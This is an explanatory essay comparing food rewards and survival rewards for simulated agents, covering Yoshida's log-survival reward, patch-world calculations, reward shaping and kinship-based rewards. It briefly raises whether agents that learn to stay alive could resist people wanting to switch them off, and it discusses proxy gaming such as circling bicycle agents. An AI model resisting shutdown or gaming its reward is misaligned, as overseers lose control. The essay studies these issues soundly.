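# Reward or Survival as the Training Objective for Simulated Agents, and How the Choice of Proxy Shapes What They Come to Want

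## What reward and survival mean for a simulated agent

Simulated agents are computer programs that act in an artificial world and, in most current work, change their behaviour in response to what happens there. Researchers use them to study how animals forage, how motivation might have evolved, and how to build robots that look after themselves. Anyone who builds one must choose a training objective. For an agent with a body to maintain, the two obvious choices are obtaining the things that keep it alive, such as food, and staying alive itself.

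*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) presents a small version of the choice between rewarding an agent for eating and rewarding it for staying alive. A creature lives on a three-by-three grid with a battery that runs from 0 to 100 and loses one unit at every step. One object on the grid is food, worth five units of charge. Another is poison, which halves the creature's chance of surviving the step. At the start, the creature does not know which object is which. The two goals conflict because Yoshida made an overfull battery dangerous. The creature is safest at a charge of 60, and at 100 it has only about a 20% chance of surviving the next step, so a creature that learned to eat as much as it could would overcharge its battery and die.

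### How an agent learns from reward

Most of this work relies on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, which for Yoshida's creature consists of its square, its battery level and the positions of the two objects. The agent picks an action, which for the creature means moving in one of four directions or eating. The world then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number calculated by the reward function. The agent's policy is the probability it gives to each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward over time.

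How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written as γ. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, so the agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Yoshida used 0.95, at which a meal ten steps away counts for 60% of a meal now and a meal a hundred steps away for about 0.6%. At 0.99, the same two meals count for 90% and 37%. Changing γ can therefore make an agent shortsighted or patient even if its reward function stays the same.

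The most common learning methods keep an estimate of future reward for every pair of state and action. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. Suppose the fraction is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.95, a meal gives a reward of 1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first meal raises the estimate for "eat when standing on food" to 0.1. The next time the agent steps onto a food square, the estimate for that step rises to 0.0095 (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1). Credit therefore spreads backwards slowly. Some methods pass it over several steps at once, but a reward that comes soon after the behaviour is still much easier to learn from than a death that may come hundreds of steps after a bad decision.

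The word "reward" also misleads people who know it from everyday speech. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that a reward in this technical sense is a signal, so the word refers to the number associated with a food pellet rather than the pellet itself. They also divide the agent's environment into an outer part and an inner part, the body, and place the source of every reward signal in the body. In this view, a falling battery level can generate reward or penalty just as a pellet can.

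### Criterion, reward and motivation

"This agent was trained to survive" can describe three quite different facts, and arguments about simulated creatures often slide from one to another.

Calling reward or survival a simulated agent's "goal" can refer to three things. The selection criterion determines which agents or behaviours a designer or an evolutionary process keeps, copies or drops. If it ranks whole lives by a score, that score is the agent's fitness, which in a simulation is whatever the designer counts rather than reproductive success, as in biology. The reward function works within a single life and gives the agent something to learn from at each step. The learned motivation is what the trained agent actually pursues.

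Singh and colleagues separate the fitness criterion from reward by using two nested searches. The outer search looks for the reward function that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness. In the inner search, each learner spends its lifetime learning how to collect the reward it has been given. In their first experiment, fitness was the number of meals an agent ate in its lifetime. The agents learned with a discount factor of 0.99, but fitness was not discounted, so a late meal counted as much as an early one. The best reward functions they found rewarded opening the boxes that held the food as well as eating.

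A designer writes the criterion and the reward but can only infer the agent's motivation. The usual test is to separate things that went together in training and watch which one the agent follows. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, retells a case from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who gave incubator-raised ducklings a tray and a tin of water every morning. On the sixth morning he left out the water. The ducklings ran to the dry tin and went through the motions of drinking and washing for about ten minutes. The next day they soon gave up, and the day after that they walked up to the tin and left. The two later mornings suggest that the water had mattered all along and that the ducklings needed time to learn that the tin no longer contained it, although an observer who saw only the sixth morning would have said that they wanted the tin.

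### The patch world

An invented example, the patch world, illustrates these distinctions with numbers. A creature has an energy level between 0 and 100. It loses 1 unit at every step, gains 20 from each meal (up to the maximum of 100), and dies at 0. It can feed in two places. The safe patch provides a meal every 10 steps and has no dangers. The rich patch provides a meal every step, but each step there carries a 1% chance of death.

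A creature in the safe patch uses 10 units and gains up to 20 in every ten steps, so it never starves if it starts with more than 10. In the rich patch, creatures live for 100 steps on average. About 37% are still alive after 100 steps and fewer than 1% after 500. Most of the extra food is also wasted, because a creature that arrives with 50 units is full after three steps and from then on can use only 1 of the 20 units in each meal.

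The safe patch is better for survival over any period, but which patch provides more meals depends on how long one counts. Over the first 100 steps, the safe patch yields 10 meals and the rich patch averages about 63, including creatures that die early. Over a whole life, the rich patch averages about 100 meals, which the safe patch matches after 1,000 steps and then exceeds. Rewarding meals therefore favors the same patch as rewarding survival only if the designer counts meals over more than about 1,000 steps.

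### Survival as a reward, a filter or a side effect

Rewarding survival requires a definition of it, and much later work follows the one given by Ashby, a British psychiatrist. He defined survival as behaviour that takes no "essential variable" outside the limits within which the animal can live. Each species has its own essential variables. Systolic blood pressure is one for humans, because a man soon dies if it falls from 120 to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. The patch world has a single essential variable, energy, but the rich patch also contains an outside hazard that no amount of energy protects against.

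Survival can itself be the reward. Yoshida replaced the usual reward with an "alive flag", 1 for alive and 0 for dead, and derived from it a reward based on the chance of still being alive at the next step. The agent never receives a positive reward for food, so it has to learn that food helps it survive.

Survival can also be part of the selection criterion. When a population of creatures live, die and copy themselves, any behaviour that helps them survive long enough to copy will spread, even if no creature ever receives a signal about life or death. Ashby called it a truism that "the dead cannot breed". The creatures may learn from a quite different reward, or not learn at all.

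Survival can also be neither. A patch-world creature might receive a reward of 1 for each meal and nothing else. Death carries no penalty of its own, but it ends the meals, so a creature with a high enough discount factor learns to avoid dying only as a means to more food. The same holds for almost any other reward that a creature can collect only while alive. An observer who saw the creature avoid danger could not tell from that alone which of the three arrangements had produced the behaviour.

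Reproduction complicates the filter because selection then favors the creatures that leave the most copies, even if they don't live the longest. Suppose that in the patch world a creature splits in two after every fifty meals. In the rich patch fifty meals take fifty steps, and 60.5% of creatures live that long, so the population there grows by a factor of 1.21 every fifty steps. In the safe patch every creature survives, but fifty meals take 500 steps. After 500 steps, a founder in the safe patch has become two creatures, while a founder in the rich patch has on average 6.7 living descendants. Selection would therefore fill this world with creatures from the rich patch, even though most of them die young.

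Ashby borrowed a classification of animal behaviour that separates "self-maintaining" acts, such as feeding and flight, from "race-maintaining" ones. He claimed only that survival measures how well adapted the self-maintaining acts are in simple organisms. He also asked whether anyone would want to call the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes the better adapted of the two, and admitted that the question had no easy answer.

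### From the homeostat to the Cyber Rodents

The earliest machines in this line had no reward. Ashby's homeostat, built in 1948, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose deflection sent a current to the other three. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either settled at the centre and returned there after a push, or ran away to the side. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a relay moved a switch to a new setting taken from a table of random numbers, and kept doing so until the magnets came back. The switches allowed 390,625 combinations. In one trial Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth held. The machine dropped settings that let a magnet swing too far and kept the first that did not, without measuring how good any setting was. This is selection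 by survival applied to the machine's own wiring, and Ashby drew the parallel with natural selection.

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two wheeled "tortoises" in December 1949. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes each as having two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" and two motors. The machine steered towards moderate light and swerved away from bright light. A hutch held a battery charger, and according to Walter, a weak battery dulled the response to glare, so that the tortoise would head in and recharge. The BBC filmed one of them, Elsie, returning to the hutch, but after examining the film closely, Holland concludes in *The first biologically inspired robots* that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to give her a straight path. Walter had built in the reflexes, and Elsie learned nothing from recharging.

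Yoshida's survey of the field describes the work that followed, starting with Toda's 1962 design for a "fungus-eater". Toda used this imagined robot to work out, from decision theory, what functions an autonomous creature would need to survive in a natural environment. Other researchers then built simple robots that could keep themselves supplied with energy. By 1992 Lin was comparing reinforcement-learning systems on a simulated survival task, and these systems needed a reward function. Yoshida complains that in the decades since, nearly everyone has written the reward by hand, with no guarantee that an agent that maximised it would survive.

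The Cyber Rodents, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005, combined learning and selection in one colony. The small wheeled robots hunted for battery packs on the floor and, in Doya's summary, exchanged "genes" by infrared, so the group worked under the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction. In MIT Technology Review's *i rodent*, Doya points to a robot that just sat there and calls it lazy because it would not spend energy to get a reward. His group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) also used the robots to study reproduction, and OIST's *Look Who’s Evolving Now* reports that different mating strategies evolved in the colony. According to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) moved to simulations in which energy levels govern birth and death, and the rewards evolve.

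### Four positions and what divides them

Designers have chosen what to reward in four ways. One is to reward simple things such as food, because the signal is quick and easy to learn from. Another is to reward survival, as Yoshida does, because that is closer to the real aim. A third is to reward bodily balance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as a reduction in drives, where a drive is the distance of some internal variable from its best level. The fourth is to specify which agents live and reproduce, and let useful rewards evolve through selection. These approaches can be compatible. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that if rewards depend on bodily set points and evolution supplied those set points, then explaining the goals also requires explaining the evolution.

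The disagreement is about three questions. How far does a proxy such as food diverge from the real aim when an agent optimises it hard, as Goodhart's law predicts? What does an agent come to want under each kind of training, given that its motivation need not match its reward or the criterion that selected it? And does an agent that learned to keep itself alive become dangerous to people who may want to switch it off?

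## The case for simple rewards such as food

Rewarding a creature for eating gives it a signal at the moment it does something useful. The program can count meals without error, and the designer needs no theory of what makes a creature's life go well. The most ambitious defence of simple rewards is that they can produce a wide range of abilities, despite the obvious worry that a creature rewarded for eating will learn to do little else.

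### How much a simple reward demands

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. They imagine a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. These abilities don't need separate rewards, because a squirrel that lacks them goes hungry.

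The argument for simple rewards depends on a complicated environment, which makes almost any goal difficult, so an agent that does well must have acquired a range of skills. Silver and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, make tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. They add that a squirrel maximising its survival time would develop much the same abilities as one minimising hunger. If they are right, either food or survival would be enough as an objective, and a designer who prefers food needs some further reason.

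The usual reason for rewarding food is that it is easier to learn from, but the best example Silver and colleagues give is an agent that learned without intermediate rewards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of 0 at every move until the game ended, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned openings, tactics and when to play safe. But a board game ends within a few hundred moves, and AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast an agent will learn, and they say that in a very long or endless stream of experience it cannot learn at all without feedback along the way.

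For a simulated forager, the best evidence comes from *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025). Its environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. Cows provide food but run out locally, lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. At each step, the agent earns 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. The reward has no term for exploration or memory.

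In arenas they had never seen, and with learning switched off, trained agents explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches by direct routes. They favoured patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Performance fell sharply when Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the agent's recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, with a network that has no memory.

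Two details weaken this as support for rewarding food. The reward covers four bodily variables and gives nothing extra for overeating, so it is close to a reward for bodily balance. Reward alone was also enough only in small arenas; in large ones, agents did worse without a second training signal that taught them to predict their own position.

Many simulated worlds are also much simpler than ForageWorld. *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides from McGill University, accepts that the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis but says that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not. To maximise its meals, a patch-world creature would only need to pick a patch and eat, so no amount of training there would teach it to plan.

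### Replies to "Reward is enough"

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised Silver and colleagues for conflating evolution with learning within one lifetime. Maximising reward was enough to produce perception and language if "reward" means reproductive success over many generations. But if it means a signal that one brain learns from, Byrnes thinks the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn by predicting their senses, and some of their circuits do not learn.

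Byrnes's main example is a young bird learning to sing. The bird must also divide its time between practice and foraging, and a bad singer needs more practice than a good one. If one reward, based on how good the song sounds, guided both the singing and the decision to practise, the birds that most need practice would find it least rewarding. Byrnes says evolution solved this by sending separate signals to the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that decides whether to practise. He mentions "Don't die" in passing as another aim that cannot serve directly as a reward within a life, but gives no argument for that. Yoshida's creature, which learned from an alive flag, is a counterexample, though its world had only nine squares.

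In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that a reward must be a single number. Animals have separate drives for things such as food, water, warmth and company, and the value of each changes with the state of the body. Animals need to respond to pain immediately but can go hours or days without eating. Adding up rewards with fixed weights also rules out some compromises, and an agent that has only seen the total must learn again if the weights change. An agent that receives hunger and thirst as separate numbers can change its priorities at once.

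This objection favours using several simple rewards over one, but does little to weaken the case for simple rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the pebble collector has an unusually easy task because it gets a clear reward for every success, and that few problems requiring general intelligence offer such clear and frequent rewards. They also find the example alarming because it reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes everything within reach.

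Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the whole approach and traces it to radical behaviourism and *Homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested agent of economic theory. Silver and Sutton have since proposed a way for users to correct simple rewards, which Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An AI system would learn from simple measurements of the world, such as a user's exam results, and the user's feedback would adjust which measurements counted.

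### A small set of instincts

In 2022 a small group from Hamburg started a project called aintelope to find out how many simple rewards a creature would need, if several are better than one. The group followed a proposal by Byrnes to reverse-engineer human social instincts, the innate brain circuits that generate rewards. It collected more than 60 candidate instincts and set out to show that a fairly simple set could shape complex behaviour in a single agent and cut its training time. It then hoped to show that a few instincts could produce prosocial behaviour in groups, ideally with agents that acted as though they valued altruism or honesty.

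By early 2024 the team had built a simulated savanna and run agents with several instincts, but had reported no measurements relevant to these aims. It does not appear to have published a test of the hypothesis since. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, a profile of the founder, lists a 2026 project on a different problem, detecting agents inside complex systems.

Two members of the project did publish a related set of benchmarks. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, put standard learning algorithms on a grid with five by five usable squares, trained each for a million steps and tested it for 400. For comparison they also ran an agent that acted at random and one that followed hand-written rules. These are the average scores per step in three of the tasks:

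| Task | Random agent | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Eat, with penalties for too little and too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Share one food square with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 41.50 |

The DQN algorithm, which learns estimates of future reward much like those in the first section, almost matched the hand-written rules when more food was always better. When overeating was penalized, it did no better than chance after a million training steps. This is good evidence that a plain food reward is easy to learn from, although how easy depends on the algorithm. Another algorithm, A2C, scored below the random agent even on the easiest task.

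The sharing task gives less reason to hope that agents will learn to cooperate easily. Pihlakas and Pyykkö rewarded the prosocial act itself by giving agents points whenever they let the other one eat, but the trained agents still did barely better than agents acting at random.

The ecosystem simulator Ecotwin provides some support for built-in instincts. In *The Ecosystem Path to AGI*, Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021) gave each animal fixed reflexes and a "happiness" network that turns inputs such as water, energy and smells into one number. The animal learns from changes in that number. In a world with lethal dangers, some agents with reflexes did better than agents that had to learn everything from reward, which makes sense because an agent cannot learn from a mistake that kills it.

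### What delay costs a learner

The patch world shows how much harder it is to learn from survival than from food. A creature that starts with 60 units of energy and never eats dies at step 60. If it eats once, at step 10, its energy goes from 50 to 70 and it dies at step 80.

Under a food reward, the meal is worth 1 immediately. Under a reward of 1 for each living step, it earns nothing extra for the next 50 steps, because the creature would have been alive then anyway. The benefit is the 20 steps after that. Seen from the moment of eating, their value is

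γ⁵⁰ + γ⁵¹ + … + γ⁶⁹ = γ⁵⁰(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99 this comes to about 11.0, so a patient creature has a much larger incentive to eat under the survival reward. At 0.95, the value Yoshida used, the figure is 0.99, almost the same as the food reward. At 0.9 it is only 0.045, because the creature would collect 9.95 over its remaining 50 steps without the meal and eating raises the total to just 9.99. In a world with any randomness, that difference would be very hard to notice.

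Raising the discount factor fixes the incentive, but the creature can still take a long time to discover it. Suppose the creature keeps one estimate of future reward for each energy level and, as in the first section, moves it a tenth of the way towards its new value on each visit. In every life it passes once through each level from 70 down to 1. After the first life all the estimates are 0.1, because the creature was alive at every step and has no sign yet that low energy leads to death. That information moves up at most one level per life, so for the first 50 lives the creature rates having 50 units as highly as having 70. The gap between the two estimates takes about 600 lives to reach half its final size. With a food reward, the estimate of a meal's reward gets halfway to its final value after seven meals.

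Better algorithms narrow this gap by passing credit back over many steps at once. Training over 600 lives may be acceptable in a fast simulator, but it would be a serious problem for a robot with one battery and one body. The food reward arrives quickly, but it is 1 whether the meal adds twenty steps of life or, for a creature already at 95 units, only five.

### Why evolution would produce a taste for food

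A version of the same problem arises in natural selection, and economists have asked what solution selection would produce. Selection favors animals that leave more descendants, so why do animals enjoy sugar, warmth and sex, when they could simply want as many descendants as possible?

Arthur Robson, in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), starts from the fact that animals meet situations their ancestors never met, where a fixed list of responses would fail. An animal that values outcomes, such as having eaten, can learn for itself which of its options lead to them. Over thousands of generations, selection sets how much animals value each outcome, while each animal learns current details, such as where the food is this year.

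In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argue that caring about descendants alone would work for an animal that correctly understood how its actions affect the number of its descendants. Real animals lack this understanding, because one life contains too few births, too long after the decisions that led to them, for an animal to work out that fat and sugar helped. A direct taste for food makes up for that ignorance, so the case for such tastes weakens as the agent understands its world better.

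The delays are long even in the patch world. A creature in the safe patch would reproduce after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for reproducing would then be worth less than 0.007 at the start.

Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about taste. A sensor that responds to a nutrient rewards the animal as it eats, long before the nutrient benefits it. For salt alone, animals have taste receptors, internal signals about what they have swallowed, and sensors that detect how concentrated their blood is. Simulation supports this too. In Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty experiment, the best reward function took thirst into account, although drinking itself added nothing to fitness.

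This is why a food reward can be the right tool for a limited learner whose real aim is something else. It also means that a taste for food is only as good as the link between getting food and leaving descendants in the world where the taste evolved.

### Adding a food reward without changing the aim

A designer who wants an agent to survive and to learn quickly could keep the survival reward and add a reward for food. But the extra reward can change which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this can happen in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They described an earlier experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

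Their solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the quantity

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that, whatever the potential, adding these rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged. When the discounted extra rewards are summed over a life, all the potentials cancel except −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, provided the potential of death is zero. The creature cannot change where it started, so the extra rewards cannot affect which policy is best. They also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form makes the wrong policy best in some world.

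In the patch world, a suitable potential would be energy divided by 20. At a discount factor of 0.99, a meal that takes the creature from 50 units to 69, after the step uses one unit, immediately adds 0.92 to its reward. A step without food, from 50 to 49, subtracts about 0.07, so the creature gradually loses the reward for eating as its energy runs down. If it dies in the rich patch with a full battery, it loses the whole potential of 5 in one step.

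A plain bonus of 1 per meal is not offset in this way. Without discounting, a creature that eats, runs down and returns to the same energy level has gained 1, whereas a potential would give it 0. With discounting, the bonus still does not match any potential. If a creature in the rich patch at 100 units eats at every step, it is back at 100 after one step, having received 1, and the formula gives a potential of −100 at 100 units. If it fasts for 19 steps and eats on the twentieth, it also returns to 100, but the formula gives about −4.5, and the same state cannot have both potentials.

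The difference affects what the creature should do. With a reward of 1 per living step and a discount factor of 0.99, the safe patch is worth 100 and the rich patch about 50. Adding a bonus of 1 per meal narrows the gap to roughly 110 against 100. A bonus of 2 reverses the order, to about 120 against 150, so the best policy is to move to the rich patch, where creatures die young. If the extra reward comes from the potential instead, a designer can multiply it by ten and the safe patch is still the better choice.

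An inaccurate potential only slows learning down. But the guarantee requires the designer to have already put the real aim in the reward, and it covers only optimal policies. A creature that stops learning early may still behave differently because of the extra reward.

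## The case for survival as the objective

If a designer has to put the real aim into the reward, survival is the obvious candidate for a creature that looks after itself. Yoshida argues that a reward invented by a designer may be good enough for a simple task, but a badly made one could cause serious problems for an agent that learns for days or months. The bonus of 2 per meal in the patch world illustrates the danger. A creature that learned only briefly might never notice that the rich patch gives more reward, while one that learned thoroughly would move there and die young.

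A designer who rewards food also has to decide how much danger a meal is worth, and the right answer depends on the creature's state. Suppose a patch-world creature has 5 units of energy left and the next meal in the safe patch is ten steps away. It will starve if it stays there. One step in the rich patch would bring a meal at a 1% risk of death, so it should go. With 60 units, it can live in the safe patch indefinitely, and the same meal is not worth any risk. Under a fixed food reward, the meal has the same value in both cases, whereas under a survival reward, its value is how much it raises the creature's chance of staying alive.

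### Turning survival into a reward at every step

Yoshida starts from the aim of staying alive for the next T steps. Let pₜ be the creature's chance of surviving step t, given the state it is in. For any one course of events, the chance of surviving all T steps is the product

p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ₋₁, with the last factor belonging to the final step.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up rather than multiplying them, but the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Yoshida therefore sets the reward to

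rₜ = log pₜ.

If a creature goes through three steps with survival chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it has a 36% chance of surviving all three. The rewards are the natural logarithms of those chances, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

The best possible reward is 0, for a step with no danger. In the patch world, a well-fed creature receives 0 for a step in the safe patch and about −0.01 for a step in the rich patch, so it prefers the safe patch at any discount factor, no matter how much food the rich patch offers.

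Yoshida's derivation adds up the rewards for all T steps, as though the creature stayed alive throughout. Because the rewards are all zero or negative, a program that stopped counting when the creature died would make death a way to avoid later penalties. A creature expecting penalties of 3 in total could eat something with a 50% chance of killing it. It would incur a penalty of 0.69 for the risk, but its expected later penalties would fall to 1.5, so its total would improve from −3 to −2.19.

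### The grid experiment

In Yoshida's grid world, a creature with battery level E survives each step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating poison halves that probability. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives a reward with a penalty of (E − 60)²/1000, plus a further penalty of 0.69 for eating poison. The energy penalty grows with distance from a set point of 60, much like the rewards other researchers use for bodily balance.

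Under this formula, the value of food depends on the battery level. A meal that raises the battery from 50 to 55 cuts the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025, while one that raises it from 65 to 70 increases the penalty from 0.025 to 0.1. The penalty for eating poison is the same as for spending one step about 26 units away from the ideal level.

After every 1,000 lives of training, Yoshida switched learning off and tested the creature for another 1,000 lives. An agent that acted at random had a median lifetime of less than 25 steps. The creature's median rose well above that as training went on. Its battery stayed close to 60, it ate more food over time, and the median number of poison objects it ate was zero in every test.

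The experiment shows that an agent can learn from this reward in a very small world. It doesn't show that the reward keeps an agent alive longer than a hand-made reward would, because Yoshida compared the agent only with random behaviour. He also discounted later rewards, although the derivation counts every step equally.

The smooth survival curve made the task easier. Yoshida's method requires the chance of survival to be above zero in every state, so that danger rises gradually and the creature gets a warning well before its battery runs out. In the patch world, a creature in the safe patch is as safe with 2 units as with 90, but dies at 0. Its reward would be zero at every step until it starved, then minus infinity, which would bring back the long delay between a missed meal and its consequences.

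Someone also has to supply the survival curve. Yoshida assumes that the agent or its body knows the chance of survival, and in the grid world he wrote the formula himself, including the 60 and the 1000. The designer therefore specifies a survival curve by hand instead of a reward. This is still progress, because a survival curve describes a fact about the body that the designer can check against actual deaths, whereas a food bonus has no correct value. But the check takes a lot of data when deaths are rare. Telling a 1% risk per step from a 2% risk takes well over a thousand steps and many deaths. Yoshida suggests that evolution could supply the curve, and he accepts that another reward might teach the same behaviour faster.

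### Why log survival is still a proxy

The rewards add up to the logarithm of the survival chance for one course of events. A creature's behaviour can lead to many courses of events, depending on luck, and its true chance of survival is the average of the chances over all of them. An agent trained on Yoshida's reward instead maximises the average of their logarithms. That average is never greater than the logarithm of the average chance, so the agent maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of its true chance of survival.

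Maximising the bound can lead to the wrong choice. For example, option A might always give a creature a 0.5 chance of survival, while option B gives it a 0.99 chance with probability 0.6 and a 0.05 chance with probability 0.4.

| Option | Chance of survival | Logarithm of that chance | Expected log survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.614 | −0.49 | −1.20 |

On average, 614 out of 1,000 creatures would survive with option B and 500 with option A, yet the reward favours A. The logarithm treats a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 as equally bad as a fall from 0.05 to 0.005, although the first lowers the chance of survival by 45 percentage points and the second by 4.5. An agent trained this way will therefore put too much weight on avoiding situations in which it is almost certain to die. The error disappears if luck makes no difference to the creature's chances. The error was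 probably small in Yoshida's grid, because a creature that stays near 60 and avoids poison faces about the same danger in every life.

A designer could make the reward match survival exactly by giving 1 if the creature is alive after T steps and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward would then equal the chance of survival, but the creature would get only one signal per life, at the end.

A reward of 1 for every living step comes sooner than a reward for surviving to a set step, but it measures average lifespan rather than the chance of reaching that step. Suppose one behaviour guarantees 500 steps of life, while another kills half the creatures immediately and gives the rest 2,000 steps. The first is better if the goal is to survive 400 steps, but the second gives a longer average life, 1,000 steps against 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for living steps favours the first again,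 by about 99 to 50. A designer who decides to reward survival still has to choose between the chance of reaching a set step, average lifespan and discounted lifespan.

### Rewarding the survival of genes

A designer can also reward the survival of an agent's genes beyond its own life. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) does this with a reward based on kinship. Each agent carries a list of numbers as its genes, and the kinship between two agents is the fraction of places where their lists match, so an exact copy has a kinship of 1. At every step, an agent's reward is the sum of its kinship with all living agents, including itself. When it dies, it also receives a final reward for the relatives that will be alive afterwards, with later steps discounted.

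The final reward gives an agent a reason to prepare for its family's future. Calculating it directly would require running the simulation far beyond the agent's death, so Abrantes and colleagues estimate it from the future rewards its surviving relatives expect.

They tested the reward in a grid world with five founders, each with its own genome. An agent had to eat one unit of food per step and could attack its neighbours, taking half the stored food of any it killed. An agent of fertile age with enough food produced an exact copy of itself. Agents could see how closely they were related to those nearby.

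At first, the agents learned to find food and attack anyone they met. As they got better at foraging, they began to reproduce, so they met and attacked more of their relatives, and the average lifespan fell. They then learned to spare their relatives, and lifespan reached its highest point. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food, which an agent that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to do. The population grew, but the average lifespan fell again.

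Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries many versions of a neural network and moves towards the ones that score well. Agents trained with their method formed larger populations and lived longer. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. The comparison is fairly weak, because CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the other agents are learning too. The reward requires a complete record of every living agent's genes, so it only works in a simulation. The run that produced the sacrifices used a denser version of the reward, which suggests that delayed signals were still a problem.

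Adding up relatives can also favour reckless strategies. Suppose a strategy gives a family an even chance, each generation, of tripling in size or being wiped out. Average family size grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, or about 58 over ten generations, but only one family in 1,024 survives that long. As a possible solution, Abrantes and colleagues propose rewarding the logarithm of the family's growth. They call this the Kelly reward, after a rule for deciding how much to bet.

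The logarithm made Yoshida's reward too cautious for one creature, but it can be right for a family. Suppose the outcome of option B depends on the weather, which changes every generation and affects the whole family at once. Before counting births, A would shrink the family to 50% of its size each generation, while B would typically shrink it to about 30% per generation in the long run, so the family would do better with A, as the expected logarithm implies.

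*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) uses the same measure of kinship, written h. Rosseau and colleagues first tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can help the other by giving up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Both players do better if both help than if neither does, but each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. They rewarded each agent with its own payoff plus h times the other player's. Helping then changes an agent's reward by hb − c, so the agent should help whenever hb is greater than c, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule.

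The experiment used 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each. An agent could recognise each opponent but not see its genes, so it had to learn whom to help by trial and error. The agents ended up helping opponents roughly as Hamilton's rule predicts. For example, if the recipient gains twice what the helper loses, the rule favours helping anyone who shares more than half of the helper's genes. Without the kinship term in the reward, none of the agents learned to help. The result is weak evidence on whether evolution would produce such behaviour, because the reward already contained the rule.

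Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards for worlds in which agents live, die and reproduce. The longevity reward sums h over each distinct living genome, counting it once however many agents carry it. The replication reward adds h for every birth and subtracts it for every death. The combined reward sums h over every living agent, as Abrantes and colleagues did.

Suppose an agent has three living copies of itself, and two other agents share a single genome that matches half of the first agent's genes. The table illustrates the difference by showing what the first agent would receive at a step when each event happened.

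| Event | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| One more copy is born | 1.5 | +1 | 6 |
| The three copies die | 1.5 | −3 | 2 |
| The two half-relatives die | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Under the longevity reward, extra copies are useful only as insurance. Rosseau and colleagues expect agents to learn to reproduce anyway, because no individual lives forever. Without discounting, the replication reward adds up to the change in the number of relatives between the start and the end. A family that nearly died out would therefore get the same total as one that was never in danger, if both began and ended at the same size.

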